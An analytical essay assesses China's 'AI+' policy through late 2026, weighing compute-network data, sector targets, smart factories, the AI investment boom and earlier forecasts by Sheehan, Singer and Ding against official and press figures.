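The government returned to coordination in the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford collection of specialists' reactions, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China argues that US export controls are pushing China to get more out of the hardware it has. She points to a national network that would send work to underused data centres, tighter control over where local governments build, and support for public cloud services. She writes that officials had rushed to build data centres to meet their targets, often without regard to power supply or demand. Schaefer considers advanced chipmaking an engineering problem that the state can do little more to speed up, but she thinks it can intervene directly in infrastructure.

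She bases her case for cloud services on CAICT data showing cloud utilisation of about 28% in China, against roughly 60% in the United States. State-owned firms and government agencies have tended to install their own servers, which leaves small data centres competing for the same scarce chips. Large cloud companies can share chips among many customers and have better tools for doing so.

The plan is also more open about self-reliance than clause 9. In DigiChina's forum, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute quotes its aim of "self-reliant, controllable" inputs for AI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute adds that the government wants to buy computing services, support the leasing of compute and lower its cost for small firms. These measures are more concrete than anything in clause 9, though he mentions no target for chip performance or capacity.

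By the end of July 2026, a national platform was monitoring 1.45 million of China's 2.45 million PFLOPS of AI computing capacity, or 59% (Gao and Xiang 2026, *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*). The figures come from the National Data Administration, an agency under the NDRC. Monitoring is a necessary step, but a data centre can appear on the platform without ever taking a job from another province. *已有140万PFLOPS智能算力接入全国一体化算力网试验验证平台* (Wang 2026) describes 1.4 million PFLOPS as connected to a platform for testing and verification, which suggests that the network was still at a trial stage in July.

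A separate platform of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) includes a compute "supermarket". It has more than 10,000 registered firms, over 200 suppliers and some 2,000 products, according to Economic Daily's *全国一体化算力统筹迈出新步伐* (2026). The state newspaper does not report how much computing has been sold, but it admits that sites are scattered, that officials lack a clear inventory of resources and that regions do not coordinate enough.

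Wang reports that the eight national hubs hold over 80% of China's intelligent compute. A month later, Gao and Xiang give over 85%, but their figure also includes three zones for the joint development of computing and power, so the difference is not proof of rapid concentration. Neither figure measures East-West Compute Transfer, because the eight hubs include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and a new data centre just outside Shanghai can raise the share without moving any work west.

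China had 52 clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips each at the end of September 2026, according to *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90% of total computing capacity* (Liu, 2026). *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (Global Times, 2026) reports 42 "large" clusters at the end of 2025, but may use a different threshold. Ten thousand chips is now a modest size. CAICT reports that the American company xAI has 230,000 Nvidia chips in one cluster and planned 550,000 for the first phase of the next. Huawei and Alibaba are working on "supernodes", such as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which link hundreds of processors so closely that they act as one machine.

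### The capacity and utilisation figures

MIIT reported total computing capacity of 2,592 EFLOPS for September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier, which implies about 1,050 EFLOPS in September 2025, a month after the State Council published the Opinions. This growth is only weak evidence that clause 9 worked, because companies must have ordered or started building much of the new capacity before the Opinions came out. The total also counts chips at their rated speeds, whether or not anyone is using them.

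MIIT and the National Data Administration probably count computing capacity differently. MIIT reported 2,185 EFLOPS for the end of June, and the Administration reported 2,450 for the end of July. If the two figures were comparable, capacity would have grown by 265 EFLOPS in July but only 142 in August and September combined. Growth is better measured using one agency's figures.

The official figure that looks most like a utilisation rate measures the share of rack space that has equipment in it. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives an "overall utilization rate" of 71.4% for computing facilities, but the Chinese version, Zhou and Tang's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026), uses the term 上架率 for this share. A rack full of idle chips therefore counts as fully occupied. The rate also covers computing facilities in general, including those without AI chips.

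The director of a data centre in Shandong that trains and runs industrial models told Economic Daily that its utilisation was close to 100%. The article does not explain how the centre measures utilisation, and one centre's figure cannot show how heavily data centres are used across the country. The share of available chip-hours that customers use would be a test of coordination, but MIIT's announcements for June and September did not include it.

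Computing work may become easier to coordinate as more of it shifts to inference. Liu Wenqiang, a vice president of CCID, expects nearly 10,000 EFLOPS of computing capacity by 2030, with 85% used for inference. That implies growth of about 37% a year from September 2026, far below the recent pace. Inference consists of many small, separate requests, which a platform can send to distant sites much more easily than a training job. Beijing also already wants companies to use Chinese chips for inference.

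## Judging the rollout by ministries and provinces

The NDRC began to add detail to the Opinions at a press briefing on 29 August 2025, three days after the State Council published them. Huo Fupeng, who heads the NDRC's centre for innovation-driven development, called the next one to two years a "critical window" for putting AI to use, according to Xinhua's *China aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors* (2025). His colleague Zhang Kailin promised sector-specific plans, common standards and government-led investment.

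Zhu reports in *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap* that Zhang also said the NDRC would "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" and follow-the-crowd behaviour. Chinese local governments have often subsidised the same fashionable industry at once, producing duplicate projects and too much capacity. But a call-and-response campaign depends on many provinces joining in, so the NDRC was asking them to respond eagerly without copying their neighbours.

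### The plans that followed

The NDRC and the National Energy Administration issued a plan for energy within weeks, available in English as CSET's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025). The manufacturing targets below come from CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, and the education aims from CSET's *“AI + Education” Action Plan*. MIIT released the software plan, the newest of the four, in September 2026, according to *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (闫, 2026).

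| Sector | Deadline | Main targets with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2027 | At least 5 specialised large models in deep use; at least 10 demonstration projects; 100 application scenarios; 100 technical standards |
| Manufacturing | 2027 | 3 to 5 general-purpose models in deep use; 1,000 industrial agents; 500 application scenarios; 100 datasets; 1,000 benchmark enterprises |
| Education | 2030 | None among the overall aims |
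| Software | 2028 | AI coding tools and platforms in over 20,000 major software firms; 100 benchmark agent applications; at least 5 open-source projects |

These targets are much easier to check than the national penetration rates, but most of them count things that officials choose or publish. A benchmark enterprise is a firm that officials hold up as a model for others, so officials can reach 1,000 by drawing up a list. An "application scenario" is one specific use, such as predicting faults in a power station, and the 500 could be trials or routine practices. The software target is stricter, because 20,000 firms have to adopt the tools. None of the numbers in the table measures output, cost or error rates.

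The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 made AI+ a national priority until 2030, according to Xinhua's *Smart manufacturing brings about AI-native factories in China* (2026). The national priority matters mainly because provinces write their own plans to match, as Chongqing did in July.

On 9 October 2026 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly published opinions on "new quality productive forces", Xi Jinping's term for growth through technology. These rank above the 2025 Opinions because the Party leadership also signed them. The full text from Xinhua says the "core marker" of success is a substantial rise in total factor productivity. One clause covers AI+ and gives connected cars, AI phones and humanoid robots as examples, but it does not repeat the 70% or 90% targets. Trivium China complained in 2025 that no Chinese policy it knew of contained a measure of AI's contribution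 to growth. The October text still lacks one, since total factor productivity covers every source of efficiency and the leadership set no figure for it.

An NDRC official told reporters that the same text is also meant to correct blind investment, a rush into new industries and neglect of traditional ones. The official said local governments must not use "new quality productive forces" as a pretext for bandwagon projects, and called for strict action against near-identical ones. The NDRC had given much the same warning in August 2025, evidently without enough effect. However, the official was talking about new industries in general and did not say how many of the projects involved AI.

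第一财经 reports that on 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's high-tech department, described the next stage as points, lines and surfaces. The points are single scenarios, starting with dangerous or exhausting work such as mining, work at height and disaster relief. The lines are whole industries, where pilot bases are meant to solve shared problems. The surface is rule-making, which includes detailed plans for key industries and a guide for classifying applications. Officials were still promising detailed industry plans more than a year after Zhang first did.

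### What exists and what officials have only promised

Smart factories are the clearest example of something that has been built. Wang said at the same briefing that China had more than 10,000 "advanced-level" ones, which use AI widely to inspect products, monitor production and diagnose faults, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). "Advanced" is the second-lowest of four grades, above "basic" and below "excellence" and "pioneer". Only 49 plants held the top grade in November 2026, including 34 newly added, according to Yicai's *China Expands List of Flagship Smart Factories in Industrial AI Drive* (2026). Wang gave no earlier figure for comparison with the 10,000, so it is unclear how many of these factories reached that grade even partly because of AI+.

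Xinhua describes a TCL plant in Guangzhou that makes an air conditioner every seven seconds on an unmanned line. The site cost nearly 2 billion yuan, has 32,000 sensors and can run over 2,000 AI agents at once, many of them for inspection. TCL expected to make about four million units there in 2026, half the plant's designed capacity. At a Gree factory in Zhuhai, one assembly line now needs 20 people instead of more than 70. Xinhua attributes this to an 80% automation rate, but that figure can include a lot of machinery that doesn't use AI. The NDRC wants productivity gains like this, and the State Council asked officials to soften the resulting job losses.

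These rich companies could probably have paid for such factories without AI+, while pilot bases are meant for firms that can't afford them. Liu Zhenzhong, who works at an NDRC research institute, says in Wallstreetcn's *中共中央、国务院：部署19项重点举措，全面实施“人工智能+”行动* that AI is hard and expensive to put to use. He expects the bases to cut what firms spend on failed trials.

In November 2026 the NDRC was still building bases in manufacturing, energy, transport and healthcare. Wang described what they would do but did not say how many were finished or how many firms had used one. Until the NDRC publishes those figures, the bases count only as promises.

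### The forecasts about investment

Soon after the release, two Carnegie researchers predicted that AI+ would disappoint, largely because money was short. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) reported that venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen by nearly 50% in early 2025 and was only $4.7 billion in the second quarter. Sheehan cited data from the provider ITjuzi showing that private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, and was $5.7 billion from January to early September 2025.

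The two sets of figures cannot both describe AI. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2025* (2025) gives $4.7 billion as the total for all venture capital in China in the second quarter, the lowest quarterly total in more than ten years. If AI start-ups had raised that much in the quarter, they would have raised only $1 billion in the other five months or so of Sheehan's period.

Singer's 50% probably has the same problem. *China VC Funding Reportedly Declines by Around 50% YoY During Jan-April 2025* (Crowdfund Insider, 2025) cites the analytics company GlobalData for a fall of that size in all Chinese venture funding. China Innovation Watch (2025) gives a drop of 45% for the first quarter, also across all sectors. Investment in AI was weak in 2025 but not collapsing. It was on course to roughly equal the 2024 total, according to Sheehan's figures, and investors had already made 507 deals by early September,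 compared with 510 in all of 2024.

Sheehan also set out the case against his own view, suggesting that the slump had special causes, including the crackdown on technology companies, the Covid lockdowns and slow licensing of chatbots. Investors had money waiting, and the Opinions were the clearest signal yet that the government wanted them to spend it on AI. Total venture funding was still about 30% lower in January to November 2025 than a year earlier, according to Crowdfund Insider's *China VC Funding Declines YoY During Jan-Nov ’25 But Deal Volume Surges* (2025).

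Investment in AI has since risen sharply, so the prediction that private money would stay away was wrong. Investment passed 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to ITjuzi data in Yicai's *China's AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026). This is over five times Sheehan's figure for all of 2024. ITjuzi may count more kinds of company than Sheehan's chart does, which would exaggerate the increase, but other data also show a boom. KPMG (2026) reports that DeepSeek alone raised $7.4 billion in the second quarter, more than all Chinese start-ups together had raised a year earlier.

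The boom is narrow, though. TMTPost's *前三季度中国股权投资市场投资超9300亿元* reports that investment in AI and robotics rose 212% in the first three quarters of 2026, to over 400 billion yuan. Total equity investment rose only 27.5%, to 936 billion yuan, so investment in everything else must have fallen by at least a tenth. Within AI and robotics, money has increasingly gone to the leading companies.

The boom is also hard to credit to AI+, because investors were putting large sums into AI outside China too. KPMG counted $227.4 billion of venture investment worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, including $65 billion for the American company Anthropic. The Opinions may have reassured Chinese investors, but DeepSeek would probably have attracted them anyway.

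Singer expected most projects to stall without patient investors. He argued that food delivery apps already worked when investors paid for their expansion, whereas a hospital may need months or years to fit AI to its procedures, its existing systems and the law. Yicai's interviews suggest that new investors are in a hurry. Cong Yonggang of Fosun Capital says companies now quote him different prices for signing within three days, a week or a month. He plans for a possible early sale of any company he backs, because going public is "truly challenging". That difficulty also weakens Sheehan's suggestion that a rising stock market would make it easier for investors to cash out. The chairman of TCL Capital is less worried and thinks a bubble can be "healthy" in a young industry.

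Investors in embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines) had become more selective by the fourth quarter. Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Investment Cools in Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports only two investments of over 1 billion yuan between the start of October and mid-November, compared with 25 in the first half of the year. Robot companies with clear uses for their products could still raise money. AI+ needs that kind of investment, but six or seven weeks is too short to show a trend.

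### Local governments' money and nerve

Sheehan also worried about the finances of local governments, which earn much less from selling land than they did during the housing boom. He cited a Rhodium Group estimate that fiscal revenue would fall to about 19% of GDP in 2025, from about 25% in 2015. Some local governments had stopped paying staff and contractors or were inventing fines. He wrote that without money for subsidies and trials, AI+ would bring plenty of urging but no new incentives.

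The reply is that the poorest places matter least, because Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and the rest of Guangdong have more money and most of the relevant companies. Companies there could show that AI is profitable, and private firms elsewhere would then copy them. The TCL and Gree factories are both in Guangdong, which fits this account, but two showcase plants do not prove that firms elsewhere are copying them.

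The NDRC's complaints in October imply that many local governments could still find money, or at least land and tax breaks, for fashionable projects, so Sheehan may have underestimated how strongly they would respond. But wasteful projects don't show that a poor city can pay to put AI in its hospitals, and there is no national total for local spending on AI+, so his forecast about local budgets remains untested.

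Sheehan also suggested that the Opinions could give officials permission to experiment with AI. They have a little less to fear if an experiment fails, and some experiments cost almost nothing. The October text probably narrows this protection. Officials can still experiment, but they now risk a reprimand if they copy a neighboring city's robot park.

### Why firms find AI hard to use

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has a more general reason for doubt. He argues that China is much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them through the economy, which he calls a "diffusion deficit". A general-purpose technology such as AI has to reach small and medium-sized businesses in many sectors, and he thinks market forces do this faster than central planning. He also says China trains top AI talent well but lacks strong institutions for training ordinary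 engineers.

Trivium China sees some truth in this, pointing to state-owned enterprises, the industrial giants that Beijing wants to lead adoption. In a 2022 survey of their executives, only 4.5% said digital transformation was meeting expectations, and 60% said it was at an early stage. A factory that keeps its records on paper has little data for an AI system to use. But Trivium China does not name the survey's organiser or give its sample size, and the survey predates both ChatGPT and AI+. The results are a reason to expect a slow start, but they do not show where these firms are now.

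Unlike Ding, Sheehan thinks China has spread technology very well for about twenty years, from factory upgrades to the mobile internet. He has doubts about AI, though, because it is much harder to fit into a business than an internet platform was. A manufacturer needs either its own skilled staff or a specialist start-up to rebuild part of its production process. State-owned enterprises are the easiest firms for the Party to mobilise, but Sheehan notes that they are not known for technical talent. Many rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models in early 2025, and he cites a later assessment that called the results "shallow, narrow, and slow".

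This prediction has held up best. Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center, told China Daily in November 2026 that the main obstacles in manufacturing are strict requirements for data and reliability, the variety of production settings, and cost, rather than the models. If an inspection system at the TCL plant misjudged 1% of this year's four million air conditioners, it would make 40,000 mistakes. A system that works there may also need new data and adjustments before it can inspect steel or medicines, so the cost falls more slowly than for an app that everyone uses in the same form.

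The surveys fit Yang's account. According to CNNIC, just over 30% of larger manufacturers were applying AI in mid-2026, which suggests adoption is well under way but far from general. The figure also fits Trivium China's expectation that consumers would take up AI faster than industry. Better models alone will probably not close the gap, though they could help if they need less data or adjustment for each new task.

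Yang also said that AI's contribution to growth would depend in the short term on investment in computing infrastructure. This is hard to reconcile with the October text, because building a data centre adds to GDP, but total factor productivity should rise only when firms produce more with the labour and capital they already have.

China does benefit from having its robot makers close to its factories. Sheehan expected this to let start-ups test a machine, fix it and try again very quickly. In KPMG (2026), Angela Chiu of KPMG China gives the same reason for the boom in robotics, saying that companies can often put robots to work in factories quickly and collect real-world data. So this part of the optimistic case is holding up, at least as an explanation of what investors are funding. Being close to factories helps less with software for offices, banks and hospitals.

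Sheehan also thought the Opinions might encourage judges to let AI companies train on copyrighted work, and that the National Data Administration could get industries to share more data. The energy plan mentions data 33 times, but firms cannot yet count on clear data rights or better datasets. In October 2026 the leadership was still telling officials to improve the rules on who owns data and who profits from it, and in November the Administration was still promising to improve datasets.

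The October text responds more directly to the gap between invention and use that Ding describes. It says that universities and research institutes should let small firms use their inventions first and pay later, and that reviewers of research projects should check whether anyone has put the results to use. By December, both measures were too new for anyone to judge their effect.

Sheehan leaned towards predicting that AI+ would fail. He expected any effect to be largest in the first two years or so, so the period for testing his forecast ends in about August 2027. He also allowed that China might spread AI faster than the United States over five to ten years, but said this would be due to economic recovery, easier technology and tenacious entrepreneurs rather than AI+. This makes his forecast about the policy hard to refute, since he has already attributed any such success to other causes.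 The investment boom, for example, removed one of his main reasons for pessimism, but it doesn't show that AI+ caused the boom.
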